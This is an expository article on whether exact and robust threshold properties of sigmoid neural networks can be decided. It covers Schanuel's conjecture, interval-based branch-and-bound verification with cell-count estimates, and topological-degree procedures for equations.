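# Robust and boundary cases in verifying sigmoid neural networks: what can be decided and what cannot

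## What it means to decide a property of a sigmoid network

Neural network verification is the attempt to prove that a trained network behaves as required on every input in a given set. Testing covers only the inputs tried, so engineers would like proofs for networks that steer vehicles or aircraft. For example, Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues (2018) verified in *Verisig* that a quadrotor controlled by a neural network would reach its goal without hitting an obstacle.

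Nobody knows whether any algorithm can settle every exact question of this sort for networks with sigmoid or tanh functions, an old and common family. The obstacle is the exponential function, which appears in the definitions of both and connects a practical engineering task to a problem in logic that has been open since the 1950s.

### The network and the property

A feed-forward network computes its output layer by layer. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the values in the layer before it, adds a constant (the bias) and applies a fixed function, the activation function, to the result. Units in the last layer often skip the activation function and output the sum itself. The sigmoid σ and the hyperbolic tangent tanh are two standard activation functions:

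σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

tanh(x) = (e^x − e^(−x)) / (e^x + e^(−x))

The sigmoid σ and tanh are smooth S-shaped curves that rise from 0 to 1 and from −1 to 1, respectively, without ever reaching either end. Tanh is a rescaled and shifted sigmoid, since tanh(x) = 2σ(2x) − 1, and most results about one carry over to the other.

Theorists usually assume that the weights and biases are rational numbers, as *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) does. This excludes no network used in practice, because computers can only store rational numbers. The theory does idealise the arithmetic, since it assumes that the network evaluates e^x exactly, while a real machine rounds.

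Each input ranges over a closed interval with rational endpoints, and together these intervals form a box. The box is closed and bounded and the network's function N is continuous, so N attains a maximum on the box. A threshold property is the claim that N(x) < c for every x in the box, where c is a rational number. If N is the steering angle that a controller commands, c might be the largest safe angle. The violation query is whether some x in the box has N(x) ≥ c. Verification tools work with this query, so "satisfiable" is the bad outcome, in which a violating input exists and the property fails.

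Many properties of a network can be expressed using one output and one threshold. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) shows how to reduce any combination of linear conditions on a network's outputs to the question of whether a single output of a slightly larger network reaches zero. The construction adds some ReLU units, which output max(0, x), and one extra input to handle strict inequalities.

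A very small network shows what the query looks like as a formula. Let it have one input x between 0 and 1, two hidden units that compute σ(x) and σ(1 − x), and an output that adds the two. Does the output stay below 5/4? Write h₁ and h₂ for the values of the hidden units, ∃ for "there exist" and ∧ for "and". The violation query is then

The formula below states that some input x between 0 and 1 makes the outputs of two sigmoid units, h₁ = σ(x) and h₂ = σ(1−x), sum to at least 5/4, where σ(t) = e^t/(1 + e^t):

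∃ x, h₁, h₂ : 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 ∧ h₁·(1 + e^x) = e^x ∧ h₂·(1 + e^(1−x)) = e^(1−x) ∧ h₁ + h₂ ≥ 5/4.

Multiplying out the fractions leaves only addition, multiplication, comparison and the exponential function. The same rewriting works for a network of any size, with one equation per unit.

School calculus is enough to answer this query. The output stays the same when x is replaced by 1 − x, and its graph bends downwards over the whole interval, so the maximum is at x = 1/2 and equals 2σ(1/2), about 1.2449. This is below the threshold, so the query is unsatisfiable and the property holds. The margin, which is the distance between the threshold and the true maximum, is about 0.005. If the threshold were 1.24, the property would fail, with x = 1/2 as a counterexample. Nobody can do this by hand for a network with thousands of units, which is why we want an algorithm.

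### Decidable, semi-decidable, undecidable

A class of yes-or-no questions is decidable if a single algorithm answers every question in the class correctly after finitely many steps, and undecidable if no such algorithm exists. It is semi-decidable if some algorithm stops with "yes" whenever the answer is yes, but may run forever when the answer is no. The standard example is whether a given computer program ever stops. This is semi-decidable, because one can run the program and wait, but Alan Turing proved that it is undecidable. People who build verification tools use related terms, calling a tool sound if its answers are always correct and complete if it always stops.

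Verification is decidable for networks that contain only ReLU units. Such a network computes a function made of flat pieces, and Bollig proves decidability by translating questions about this function into linear arithmetic. Violation queries for these networks are NP-complete, which puts them among the hardest problems whose solutions can be checked quickly, so deciding them is likely to be slow in the worst case.

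Whether verification is decidable for sigmoid networks is an open question. Isac and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they knew of no algorithm guaranteed to stop with a correct answer on every query about networks with smooth activation functions. This is a weaker claim than undecidability, because nobody has proved that such an algorithm is impossible for sigmoid networks.

### Tarski's question and Schanuel's conjecture

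The logician Alfred Tarski proved that an algorithm can decide whether any statement about the real numbers is true, provided the statement uses only addition, multiplication, order and the logical terms "and", "not", "for all" and "there exists". No algorithm can do this once the sine function is also allowed. Sine is zero at exactly the integer multiples of π, so a formula can use it to single out the integers, and arithmetic with integers is undecidable.

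The exponential function is not periodic, so the same trick does not work for it. Tarski asked whether his theorem still holds if e^x is added to the language. The real numbers with addition, multiplication, order and e^x form the real exponential field, and it is still unknown whether its theory is decidable.

Ivanov and colleagues observed that the verification question for a sigmoid network with rational weights, written out as above, is a statement about the real exponential field. An algorithm for Tarski's problem would therefore verify every such network. Isac and colleagues proved a converse for networks that may also use a less common, logarithmic activation function. According to *Complexity of Neural Network Training and ETR* (2023), the training problem for sigmoid networks is decidable if and only if the purely existential statements about the exponential field are decidable.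 If the network may also use sine activations, the training problem is undecidable.

Tarski asked whether the theory of the real exponential field is decidable. In 1996 Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie proved that it is, provided that Schanuel's conjecture is true.

Schanuel's conjecture for real numbers is that if x₁, …, xₙ are linearly independent over the rationals, then at least n of the 2n numbers x₁, …, xₙ, e^x₁, …, e^xₙ are algebraically independent. Linear independence over the rationals means that m₁x₁ + … + mₙxₙ = 0 holds for integers m₁, …, mₙ only when they are all zero. Algebraic independence means that no nonzero polynomial with rational coefficients equals zero at those numbers.

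Less formally, the values of the exponential function should satisfy no algebraic relations beyond those that follow from rules such as e^(a+b) = e^a·e^b. The conjecture is far beyond what anyone can prove. Applied to 1 and e, it implies that e and e^e are algebraically independent, but no one has even proved that e^e is transcendental, meaning that it is not a root of any nonzero polynomial with rational coefficients.

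### Telling numbers apart and proving them equal

A conjecture about coincidences among numbers bears on whether a steering angle stays below a limit, through a difficulty that recurs throughout the subject.

A real number is computable if a program can approximate it as closely as one likes. Examples are e, π, and 2σ(1/2), the maximum of the tiny network. To compare two computable numbers a and b, a program can approximate each with an error of at most 10^(−n). If the approximations lie more than 2·10^(−n) apart, the numbers are different, and the one with the larger approximation is larger. Otherwise, the program increases n and tries again. If the numbers differ by 10^(−50), the program can tell which is larger after roughly fifty digits.

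Approximating a and b more and more precisely will eventually prove that they differ, if they do. If they are equal, the procedure never stops and never proves it, because even after a thousand matching digits, the next one could differ.

No algorithm can decide, for every computable number, whether it is zero. Any computer program defines a number whose n-th binary digit after the point is 1 if the program stops at exactly step n, and 0 otherwise. This number is computable, because running the program for n steps gives the first n digits. But it is zero exactly when the program never stops, so an algorithm that could recognise zero would solve Turing's halting problem.

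Each number that comes from a sigmoid network has a definition in terms of finitely many exponentials, which gives information beyond the number's digits. For example, a computer can calculate σ(3) + σ(−3) as 1.0000… to any number of digits without proving that the sum is exactly 1. One line of algebra proves it by showing that σ(−x) = 1 − σ(x) for every x.

Number theory can also rule out an equality. The maximum of the tiny network is 2σ(1/2) = 2/(1 + e^(−1/2)). If this were rational, e would be algebraic, but Charles Hermite proved in 1873 that e is transcendental. The maximum therefore cannot equal a rational threshold, so comparing digits is certain to finish.

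Ivanov and colleagues proved, without relying on any conjecture, that reachability is decidable for networks with one hidden layer if the exponentials of the biases and of the suitably scaled interval endpoints are rational. No nonzero rational number has a rational exponential, so if the biases and endpoints are rational, this condition requires all of them to be zero. Hermite's theorem also helps with one hidden layer when the data are rational, because every constant in the problem is then a power of one transcendental number. With a second hidden layer, exponentials appear inside exponentials, as in e^e, and the proved theorems no longer suffice. Schanuel's conjecture would fill the gap. Roughly, if it is true, every exact equality among these numbers has an algebraic reason that a systematic search can find.

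### Robust formulas and boundary cases

All of this trouble arises when two quantities are exactly equal. That suggests separating the questions in which an exact equality decides the answer from those in which it does not. Franek, Ratschan and Zgliczynski (2018), in *Quasi-decidability of a Fragment of the First-order Theory of Real Numbers*, introduce the distinction with two formulas, both of them true:

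∃ x ∈ [−1, 1] : sin x = 0

∃ x ∈ [1, 2] : sin x = 1

Over the interval [−1, 1], the sine climbs from about −0.84 to about 0.84. After any small continuous change, the curve still starts below zero and ends above it, so it still crosses zero, and the formula stating that sin x = 0 has a solution in this interval remains true. Over [1, 2], the sine rises to exactly 1 at π/2 and then falls, so sin x = 1 has a solution, but sin x = 1.000001 has none.

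Franek and colleagues define robustness by comparing formulas that have the same logical form and differ only in their functions. The distance between two such formulas is the largest gap between corresponding functions anywhere on the domain. A formula is robust if, for some ε > 0, every formula at a distance below ε from it has the same truth value. Formulas that are not robust are the boundary cases.

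In machine learning, a classifier is usually called "robust" if its classification stays the same when its input changes slightly. Here the input box stays fixed and the functions change. Robustness in this sense also depends on how a formula is written. "There is an x in [0, 2] with x − 1 = 0" is robust, but writing the equation twice, joined by "and", makes it a boundary case, because the definition lets the two copies shift in different directions and lose their common solution.

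For a threshold property, let M be the maximum of N over the box, and write the violation query as "there is an x in the box with N(x) − c ≥ 0". The query is robust exactly when the margin |M − c| is not zero. If the margin is positive, changing N(x) − c by less than the margin cannot move its maximum across zero, so the answer stays the same. If M equals c, the query is satisfiable, but lowering N by any amount makes it unsatisfiable. The tiny network with threshold 5/4 is robust, but its margin is only about 0.005. A network that computes σ(x) + σ(−x), which equals 1 for every x, is a boundary case on every box when the threshold is 1.

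A class of formulas is quasi-decidable if some algorithm never gives a wrong answer and always stops on robust formulas, though it may run forever on boundary cases. Quasi-decidability is weaker than decidability, and Franek and colleagues show that it holds for certain undecidable classes whose formulas can include functions such as sine. They also argue that it is often all an engineer needs. Manufacturing is imprecise and the environment is unpredictable, so engineers already aim for designs that tolerate small disturbances, and an algorithm that handles those designs is sufficient even if it runs forever on others.

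Applied to sigmoid networks, the argument suggests that only boundary cases depend on Schanuel's conjecture and that these cases may not matter in practice, a thesis that still has to be tested. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) also separates exact from robust verification, in terms of computational complexity. It classifies robust verification as NP-complete for sigmoid, tanh and other smooth activation functions, and exact verification with some of these functions, including the Gaussian and arctan, as at least as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations has a real solution.

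The claim about the conjecture can be proved or refuted mathematically. The claim about practice is harder to settle. The engineering argument concerns designs deliberately made robust, whereas a verification query combines a trained network with a threshold that someone chose, quite possibly because it was a round number.

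## Why every robust threshold property can be decided

A short proof shows that a computer can decide every robust threshold property without assuming Schanuel's conjecture. If a network's maximum output over its input box differs from the threshold, a computer can find out which is larger by cutting the box into small enough pieces and bounding the output on each. The method only requires that a computer can approximate the exponential function. The running time grows as the gap between the maximum and the threshold shrinks, and nobody knows how to calculate it in advance.

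A network with two sigmoid units serves as the example throughout:

N(x) = σ(x + 1) − σ(x − 1), for x between −2 and 2.

Its graph is a symmetric hump that peaks at x = 0, where N(0) = σ(1) − σ(−1) = tanh(1/2) ≈ 0.462117. The slope of σ always lies between 0 and 1/4. The slope of N is the difference of two such slopes, so its absolute value never exceeds 1/4.

### Bounding the output on a whole cell

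A cell is a smaller box inside the input box. Interval arithmetic computes a range that contains every output the network produces on a cell. It works layer by layer, computing a lower and an upper bound for each unit instead of a single value.

Xiang, Tran and Johnson (2018) give the rule in *Specification-Guided Safety Verification for Feedforward Neural Networks* for activation functions that never decrease, which include the sigmoid and tanh. The weighted sum is largest when inputs with positive weights are at their upper bounds and inputs with negative weights are at their lower bounds. It is smallest when these bounds are swapped. Applying the activation function to the largest and smallest sums gives the bounds for the next layer.

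On the cell from 0 to 1/2, σ(x + 1) lies between 0.731 and 0.818, and σ(x − 1) lies between 0.269 and 0.378. The smallest value of the first minus the largest value of the second gives a lower bound of 0.354 on N, and the largest value of the first minus the smallest value of the second gives an upper bound of 0.549. The true range is much narrower, from 0.440 to 0.462. The upper bound is too high because it combines the first unit's value at x = 1/2 with the second unit's value at x = 0, although both units always receive the same x.

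Xiang and colleagues call the difference between the computed and the true width the excess width. It shrinks to zero as the cells shrink, because the computed range is never wider than a fixed multiple of the cell's width. To find this multiple, they multiply the steepest slope of the activation function by the size of the weight matrix for each layer, then multiply the results across layers. For N the multiple is 1/2, because the hidden layer contributes a factor of 1/4 and the output layer, with weights 1 and −1, contributes a factor of 2.

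The slope bound gives a sharper estimate here. On a cell of width w, every point is within w/2 of the midpoint, so N differs from its value at the midpoint by at most w/8. On the cell from 0 to 1/2, this puts N between 0.394 and 0.519. The cell counts below use this estimate.

A computer cannot write down σ(1) exactly, but it can compute a fraction slightly below it and another slightly above it, as close together as needed, rounding outwards at every step so that σ(1) stays between them. Franek and colleagues formalise this idea by calling a function interval-computable if an algorithm returns, for every cell, rational bounds that enclose all the function's values on that cell, and if for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that the bounds on any cell narrower than δ are less than ε apart.

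### The algorithm and its proof

To decide whether N(x) < c for every x in the box:

1. Start with the whole box as the only cell.
2. Compute a lower and an upper bound on N over each cell.
3. If some lower bound is above c, stop. The property fails, and every point of that cell is a counterexample.
4. Throw away every cell whose upper bound is below c. If no cells remain, stop. The property holds.
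5. Halve the remaining cells along their longest side and go back to step 2.

Practical tools also evaluate single points, which tends to find violations sooner. With c = 0.46, the midpoint of the first cell is already a counterexample.

The algorithm's answers are always correct because its bounds are correct. If it stops at step 3, some input has an output above c. If it stops at step 4, the discarded cells cover the whole box, and none contains a violation.

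To prove termination, let M be the maximum of N over the box and suppose that the margin ε = |M − c| is positive. After enough halvings, every remaining cell is narrower than the δ corresponding to ε, so its upper and lower bounds differ by less than ε. The two cases to consider are M < c and M > c.

- If M < c, consider any cell. Its lower bound is at most M, so its upper bound is below M + (c − M) = c. The algorithm throws every cell away and stops.
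- If M > c, consider a cell that contains a point where N equals M. Its upper bound is at least M, so its lower bound is above M − (M − c) = c. The algorithm stops with a counterexample.

The proof needs a single δ for each ε that works everywhere in the box. Such a δ exists because every continuous function on a closed and bounded box is uniformly continuous. In *δ-Decidability over the Reals*, Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012) use the stronger fact that an algorithm can calculate a suitable δ from ε when the function on such a box is computable. This fact comes from computable analysis, the theory of computing with real numbers through approximations. The box must also be bounded so that finitely many small cells can cover it.

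When M equals c, the algorithm never stops. The cell containing the maximum always has an upper bound of at least c, so the algorithm never discards it, and no lower bound ever rises above c. Franek and colleagues prove that a cleverer search would not help if it used only interval bounds on the functions. Suppose such a search stopped on a boundary case after computing bounds on finitely many cells. If the bounds have a little slack, some slightly different function fits all of them and has the opposite answer. The search would give the same answer for both functions, so it would be wrong about one of them. Settling a boundary case therefore requires the formula for N as well as its approximate values.

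The same method handles combinations of inequalities. In *Efficient Solving of Quantified Inequality Constraints over the Real Numbers*, Ratschan (2006) assigns each formula a number called its degree of truth. An inequality f ≥ g has degree f − g, "and" takes the smaller of two degrees, "or" takes the larger, "there exists" takes the largest degree over the variable's range, and "for all" takes the smallest. A formula is true if its degree is positive and false if its degree is negative. For a violation query the degree is M − c, so the margin is the absolute value of the degree.

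Suppose a controller has three outputs and must always give the first the highest score. A violation is an input at which y₂ ≥ y₁ or y₃ ≥ y₁, so the query is whether the larger of y₂ − y₁ and y₃ − y₁ ever reaches zero, which is again a threshold question about a single function. Ratschan's solver tries to disprove a formula and its negation in parallel. He proves that it finds the truth value whenever the degree of truth is not zero. The proof covers formulas with "for all" and "there exists" in any order, provided that every variable ranges over a closed interval. Equations need a different test, because rewriting f = 0 as a pair of inequalities gives a degree of truth that is never positive.

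### How many cells it takes

Suppose the algorithm cuts the interval from −2 to 2 into equal cells of width w. The slope bound shows that the values in every cell are below c once the peak value plus w/8 is below c, so w must be less than 8 times the margin. Since the interval has length 4, the algorithm needs about 4/(8 × margin), or 1/(2 × margin), cells. The last column of the table gives the number of cells in the final subdivision when the algorithm instead halves only the cells it has not yet cleared.

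| Threshold c | Margin | Equal cells | Cells when halving only where needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.47 | 0.00788 | 64 | 18 |
| 0.4622 | 0.0000828 | about 6,000 | about 210 |
| 0.46212 | 0.00000284 | about 176,000 | about 1,140 |

With plain interval arithmetic instead of the slope bound, the equal cells would have to be narrower, so there would be about 1.6 times as many.

Selective halving, known as branch-and-bound, saves so much work because N is far from the threshold on most of the interval. With c = 0.47, the algorithm clears the interval from 1 to 2 as one cell. N is about 0.302 at the midpoint, and adding 1/8 for the width gives an upper bound of about 0.427, which is below 0.47. The algorithm needs cells as narrow as 1/16 only between −1/4 and 1/4, whereas the uniform grid uses that width everywhere.

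The advantage of selective halving over the uniform grid grows as the margin shrinks. Near the peak, N falls below its maximum in proportion to x², so the interval where N is within a small distance m of its maximum has a length proportional to √m. The uniform grid needs a number of cells proportional to 1/margin, while selective halving needs a number roughly proportional to 1/√margin.

Bachoc, Cesari and Gerchinovitz (2021) work out the general cost in *Instance-Dependent Bounds for Zeroth-order Lipschitz Optimization with Error Certificates*. They study algorithms that know a bound on how steep a function f is and can otherwise only ask for its values at chosen points. Such an algorithm must find the maximum of f to within ε and prove that it has done so. For a function of d variables on a region X, the number of evaluations is nearly proportional to

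∫_X dx / (max f − f(x) + ε)^d.

Points where the function is far below its maximum add little to this integral, while points where it is close to the maximum can each contribute as much as 1/ε^d. A version of branch-and-bound that always splits the cell with the highest upper bound achieves this bound, and no algorithm of this kind can improve on it by more than a constant and a logarithmic factor. This result solved a problem that had been open since 1991. It applies to threshold properties because knowing the maximum to within less than the margin is enough to decide them.

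The number of inputs affects the amount of computation more than anything else. Suppose that a network has d inputs, each between −2 and 2, and that its output changes by at most a quarter of the largest change in any input. With the margin of 0.00788 from the table, a uniform grid needs 64^d cells, which is about 4,000 for two inputs, a billion for five and 10¹⁸ for ten. If the function has a single smooth peak inside the box, the integral grows roughly as 1/margin^(d/2), compared with 1/margin^d for the grid. Halving the exponent greatly reduces the computation, but it still grows exponentially with d.

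The algorithm has no such advantage on nearly flat functions. Bachoc and colleagues point out that one evaluation finds the maximum of a constant function, but proving it is the maximum takes a full grid, since there could be a narrow bump between any two points. For example, the network σ(x) + σ(−x) always equals 1. The algorithm needs about fifty cells to prove from the slope bound alone that the output stays below 1.01 between −2 and 2, and it cannot use wider cells on any part of the interval.

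Verifiers can read a network's weights, so they can do more than evaluate it at points. ReluVal, a verifier for ReLU networks from *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018), tightens its bounds by computing with symbolic expressions instead of plain numbers. Where the bounds are still too loose, it repeatedly bisects the inputs, as in the algorithm above. Still, some queries are likely to be hard for every method. Isac and colleagues note that computing a network's maximum to within a tolerance is NP-complete for both sigmoid and ReLU networks.

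Experiments with small networks show savings similar to those in the table. In *Reachable Set Estimation for Neural Network Control Systems* (2020), a uniform partition of two input angles takes 16,384 cells and 4.4 seconds. A partition that uses 1,000 simulated runs to choose where to split needs 397 cells and 0.14 seconds at the same tolerance. Xiang and colleagues split only the cells whose output range still overlaps the unsafe set, and report using 3 to 7 per cent as much computation as an earlier simulation-based method. Neither result is much evidence about networks with hundreds of inputs, where the exponential growth would outweigh such savings.

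### True claims always get a proof

The property N(x) < c is false in every boundary case (M = c), because N reaches c at its maximum. If the property is true, then M < c, so the margin is positive and the algorithm always proves the property, given enough time.

Franek and colleagues prove more generally that every false formula is robustly false if its inequalities all use ≥ and its variables range over closed intervals. A violation query is false exactly when the safety claim is true, so every true safety claim is robust.

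The geometric reason also applies to networks with several outputs. Suppose the input box and the forbidden set of outputs are both closed, meaning that each contains its own edge. The network's possible outputs on the box then form a closed and bounded set. If this set does not meet the forbidden set, the two are a positive distance apart, and a small enough change to the network cannot make them meet. If the network can produce an output strictly inside the forbidden set, it can still do so after a small enough change, and the algorithm finds the violation. The only remaining case is a network whose outputs touch the edge of the forbidden set without going inside.

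If the claim is instead that the output is at most c, a violation needs N(x) > c, so the forbidden set no longer includes c itself. The algorithm will find any violation that exists. If M equals c, the claim is true, but the algorithm never proves it.

The network σ(x) + σ(−x), whose output is always 1, shows both failures when the threshold is 1. The claim that its output stays below 1 is false at every input, but approximation cannot confirm any of these counterexamples. The claim that its output is at most 1 is true, but the algorithm runs forever without proving it.

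True claims of the form "below c" are semi-decidable, and so are false claims of the form "at most c". Using the strict form, which counts outputs equal to the limit as unsafe, therefore guarantees engineers a proof of every true claim. For the worked network, the choice of form doesn't affect termination when the threshold is rational. The network's maximum, tanh(1/2) = (e − 1)/(e + 1), is irrational because e is, so it cannot equal a rational threshold.

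### Why there is no deadline

The algorithm stops on every robust query, but the proof gives no time limit, because the number of rounds depends on the margin, which is unknown at the start. If we could calculate, from the weights, the box and the threshold, a number of rounds that is enough whenever the query is robust, we could also decide the exact question. If the algorithm had not stopped after that many rounds, the margin would have to be zero. Then M would equal c, so "below c" would be false and "at most c" would be true.

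A test that recognised robust queries in advance would do the same. If the test found a query robust, one could run the algorithm and wait for its answer, and otherwise M would equal c. Gao and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. They define robustness by relaxing formulas by a fixed amount δ, and show that if no algorithm can decide the truth of the formulas in some class, none can decide which of them are robust. For sigmoid networks with rational weights the exact question is open, so nobody knows whether a time limit or such a test exists.

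For networks whose weights may be any computable numbers, neither can exist. Gao and colleagues encode the halting problem in constants like the previous section's number. That number, b, is 2^(−t) if a certain program stops at step t and 0 if it never stops. Using −b as the output bias gives the network σ(x) + σ(−x) − b, whose output is always 1 − b, which is below 1 exactly when the program stops. If the program stops after a million steps, the margin is 2^(−1,000,000). The algorithm would eventually prove that the output is below 1, but a way to calculate a time limit for all such networks would solve the halting problem.

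An unfinished run still gives an upper bound on the margin. By the termination proof, if the bounds on every remaining cell are less than ε apart and the algorithm has not stopped, the margin is less than ε. In the worked example with c = 0.4622, twelve halvings leave some cells undecided but show that the maximum is within 0.00025 of the threshold. A δ-complete solver avoids endless runs by fixing in advance the smallest difference it will try to resolve. The algorithm here keeps going, and an observer cannot tell whether it needs one more round or will never stop.

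### Other activation functions

The proof works for any interval-computable network, not only sigmoid ones. Franek and colleagues note that being interval-computable is equivalent to being computable in the sense of computable analysis. Ivanov and colleagues observe that the sigmoid is computable. Gao and colleagues list addition, multiplication, absolute value, minimum, maximum, the exponential function, sine and solutions of well-behaved differential equations among the computable functions. Any composition of computable functions is computable, so a network built from them is too.

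This covers the error function erf, which measures area under the bell curve and solves y′ = (2/√π)·e^(−x²) with y(0) = 0. It also covers GELU, an activation function common in language models, because GELU(x) = x·(1 + erf(x/√2))/2. GELU dips slightly below zero before it rises, so the rule for increasing functions does not apply directly, but interval arithmetic can bound each factor and multiply the ranges. For sine, the bounds must account for any peak or trough inside the cell.

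The argument depends little on Tarski's question, as networks with sine activations show. Franek and colleagues point out that no algorithm can decide in general whether a computable function has a zero, even on a bounded domain. Yet the cell-splitting algorithm decides every robust threshold property of a sine network on a bounded box. Some computable functions are continuous everywhere but differentiable nowhere.

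The activation functions must be continuous, which excludes the step function that jumps from 0 to 1, used in early neural networks. If a unit's input crosses the jump inside a cell, the bounds on that unit's output stay at 0 and 1 however small the cell becomes.

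## Properties that contain equations and the degree test

Some questions about a network contain equations. An engineer may ask whether a controller ever commands a steering angle of exactly 0.4, or whether a network that predicts a system's next state has an equilibrium, meaning a state x with N(x) = x. Interval bounds can prove that an equation f = 0 has no solution in a cell, but they cannot prove that it has one. If the bounds on f are −0.001 and 0.001, f may be zero somewhere in the cell, or it may stay close to zero without ever reaching it.

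Proving that a solution exists requires continuity. A continuous curve that is negative at one point and positive at another must cross zero in between. The topological degree extends this argument to several equations at once, and it settles every robust query that has as many equations as unknowns. Queries with fewer equations than unknowns are harder, and for some kinds, no method based on interval bounds can settle every robust case.

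### Why two inequalities cannot replace an equation

Logically, f = 0 means the same as f ≤ 0 together with −f ≤ 0. The two versions differ in robustness, as the previous section's network shows:

N(x) = σ(x + 1) − σ(x − 1), for x between −2 and 2.

The network's output N(x) is 0.462 at x = 0 and falls to 0.222 at both ends of the input range, so it equals 0.4 at two inputs, near −0.862 and 0.862. The query "is there an x with N(x) − 0.4 = 0?" is robust because, after any continuous change to the output smaller than 0.062, the output is still above 0.4 at x = 0 and below 0.4 at x = 2, so it still equals 0.4 somewhere between them.

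The equation N(x) = 0.4 can be split into two inequalities, N(x) − 0.4 ≤ 0 and 0.4 − N(x) ≤ 0. N now appears twice, and the definition of robustness lets the two copies change separately. Adding a tiny ε to the left side of the first inequality turns it into N(x) ≤ 0.4 − ε, while the second still requires N(x) ≥ 0.4, so no input satisfies both. The split therefore turns a robust query into a boundary case. The same happens with every equation that has a solution, however steeply the curve crosses zero.

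The pair of inequalities has degree of truth −|N(x) − 0.4| at each x. Its maximum over the interval is 0, and Ratschan's solver stops only when the degree is not 0. Franek and colleagues call this the main weakness of the approach, which began with *Continuous First-Order Constraint Satisfaction* (2002) and continued in the 2006 solver.

Ratschan's 2006 paper avoids the problem by replacing f = 0 with |f| ≤ ε or f² ≤ ε for a small positive ε, which changes the question. With ε = 0.001, the relaxed query "does N output 0.463?" is true because the maximum of N is within 0.0009 of 0.463, even though N never outputs 0.463. Setting ε to zero would restore the original question but lose the robustness again, since x² ≤ 0 is true at x = 0 but becomes false if any negative number replaces the 0 on the right.

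### The topological degree

Suppose a function f is continuous on an interval [a, b] and is not zero at either end. Its topological degree is 1 if f is negative at a and positive at b, −1 if f is positive at a and negative at b, and 0 if f has the same sign at both ends. If the degree is nonzero, f must have a zero between a and b.

With two equations in two unknowns, f assigns an arrow in the plane to each point of a region. The degree, also called the winding number, is the number of full counter-clockwise turns the arrow makes as the point moves once counter-clockwise around the region's edge, with clockwise turns counted as negative.

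For example, take a network with two inputs and two outputs,

F(x, y) = (σ(x + y), σ(x − y)), for x and y between −1 and 1,

and ask whether it ever outputs exactly (0.6, 0.5). Let f be F minus this target. At the corners of the square, f has these values:

| Corner (x, y) | f | Direction of the arrow |
|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | (−0.10, 0.38) | mostly up |
| (1, 1) | (0.28, 0) | right |
| (−1, 1) | (−0.10, −0.38) | mostly down |
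| (−1, −1) | (−0.48, 0) | left |

The arrow makes one clockwise turn, so the degree is −1 and the network's output must equal the target somewhere in the square. We can confirm this by solving σ(x + y) = 0.6 and σ(x − y) = 0.5 by hand, which gives x = y ≈ 0.203.

In higher dimensions the degree is still an integer. If the degree is not zero, f has a zero inside the region. The degree stays the same while f changes continuously, as long as no zero appears on the boundary. If we cut the region into parts, with no zeros on the cuts, the degrees of the parts add up to the degree of the whole.

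Franek and colleagues prove a short lemma that links the degree to robustness. Suppose f has nonzero degree on a region, and let μ be the smallest size of f on the region's edge, where the size of a vector is its largest component in absolute value. Then every continuous function g that differs from f by less than μ also has a zero in the region. The proof gradually blends f into g. On the edge, every blend differs from f by less than μ, so none of them is zero there. The degree therefore stays the same, so g has nonzero degree and must also have a zero. In the example, μ is about 0.178, so any continuous function whose outputs stay within 0.178 of F's also outputs (0.6, 0.5) somewhere in the region.

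A function can have zeros even if its degree is zero. N(x) − 0.4 is negative at both −2 and 2, so its degree on [−2, 2] is 0, although it has two robust zeros there. Cutting the interval at x = 0 reveals them, because the degree is 1 on the left half and −1 on the right. Cutting [1, 2] never gives a nonzero degree for sin x − 1, because the function touches zero without crossing it.

Franek and colleagues prove that f has a zero that survives every sufficiently small change exactly when some part of the region has nonzero degree. Some older existence tests are weaker. Borsuk's theorem, for instance, can only detect zeros of odd degree, so it misses the robust zero that the pair (x² − y², 2xy) has at the origin. That zero has degree 2, because the pair's arrow turns twice as one walks once around the origin.

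### The procedure, step by step

The quasi-decision procedure, first published in a 2011 conference paper, combines the degree with the cell-splitting of the previous section. An example query is to find a point x in a box that satisfies n equations f = 0 in n unknowns and any number of inequalities g ≥ 0.

1. Cut the box into a grid of cells of width at most r.
2. Compute bounds on f and g over each cell. If every cell either has bounds on f that exclude zero or has bounds that violate the inequalities, stop. The query is false.
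3. Look at the faces between neighbouring cells. Where the bounds on f over a shared face include zero, merge the two cells into one block. Throw away every block that has such a face on the edge of the box.
4. Compute the degree of f on each remaining block.
5. If a block has nonzero degree, cut it back into small cells and compute bounds on g over each. If all the bounds are strictly positive, stop. The query is true.
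6. Otherwise halve r and start again.

As an example, the procedure can decide whether N(x) = 0.4 for some x between −2 and 2 with x ≥ 1/2. It starts with cells of width 1. The cell from 0 to 1 has degree −1, because N is 0.462 at x = 0 and 0.381 at x = 1, but the inequality check fails because part of the cell lies below 1/2. At width 1/2, the cell from 1/2 to 1 has degree −1, but the check fails again because it requires x − 1/2 to be strictly positive, and x − 1/2 is zero at the cell's left end. At width 1/4, the cell from 3/4 to 1 has degree −1, because N is 0.414 at x = 3/4. Every x in this cell is greater than 1/2, so the check passes and the procedure returns "true".

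Merging handles zeros that fall on a grid line. The equation σ(x) = 1/2 on [−1, 1] has its only solution at x = 0, which is always a grid point. The degree is undefined on a cell with a zero on its edge, so the procedure merges the two cells that meet at 0 and finds degree 1 on the resulting block. On the box [0, 1], the same solution lies on the edge of the box. A small change can push it out of the box, so the query is a boundary case, and the procedure correctly discards the block.

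The procedure stops on every robust query. If the query is false, the points where f = 0 and the points where g ≥ 0 form two closed sets separated by a gap, and a cell smaller than this gap cannot intersect both. If the query is robustly true, some region inside the box has nonzero degree and satisfies the inequalities strictly. Once the grid is fine enough to follow the edge of this region, the degrees of the blocks that cover it have a nonzero sum, so at least one block passes the test.

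The procedure needs only a small addition to handle "for all". Suppose the claim is that for every target t between 0.25 and 0.45 there is an x in [0, 2] with N(x) = t. The procedure cuts the range of t into short intervals and treats t as a parameter. If f has no zero on a block's edge for any t in an interval, the degree is the same for every t in that interval, so computing it for one t is enough. Here N(x) − t is positive at x = 0 and negative at x = 2 for every t in the range, which proves the whole claim.

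### The exact theorem

Theorem 1 of Franek and colleagues says that the class of formulas built by the following rules is quasi-decidable.

- The class contains every formula ∃x ∈ B : f₁ = 0 ∧ … ∧ fₙ = 0 ∧ g₁ ≥ 0 ∧ … ∧ gₖ ≥ 0, where all the functions are interval-computable, B is a box with rational corners in m variables, k is any number including 0, and either n ≥ m or n = 0.
- If U is in the class and I is a closed bounded interval with rational endpoints, then ∀x ∈ I : U is in the class.
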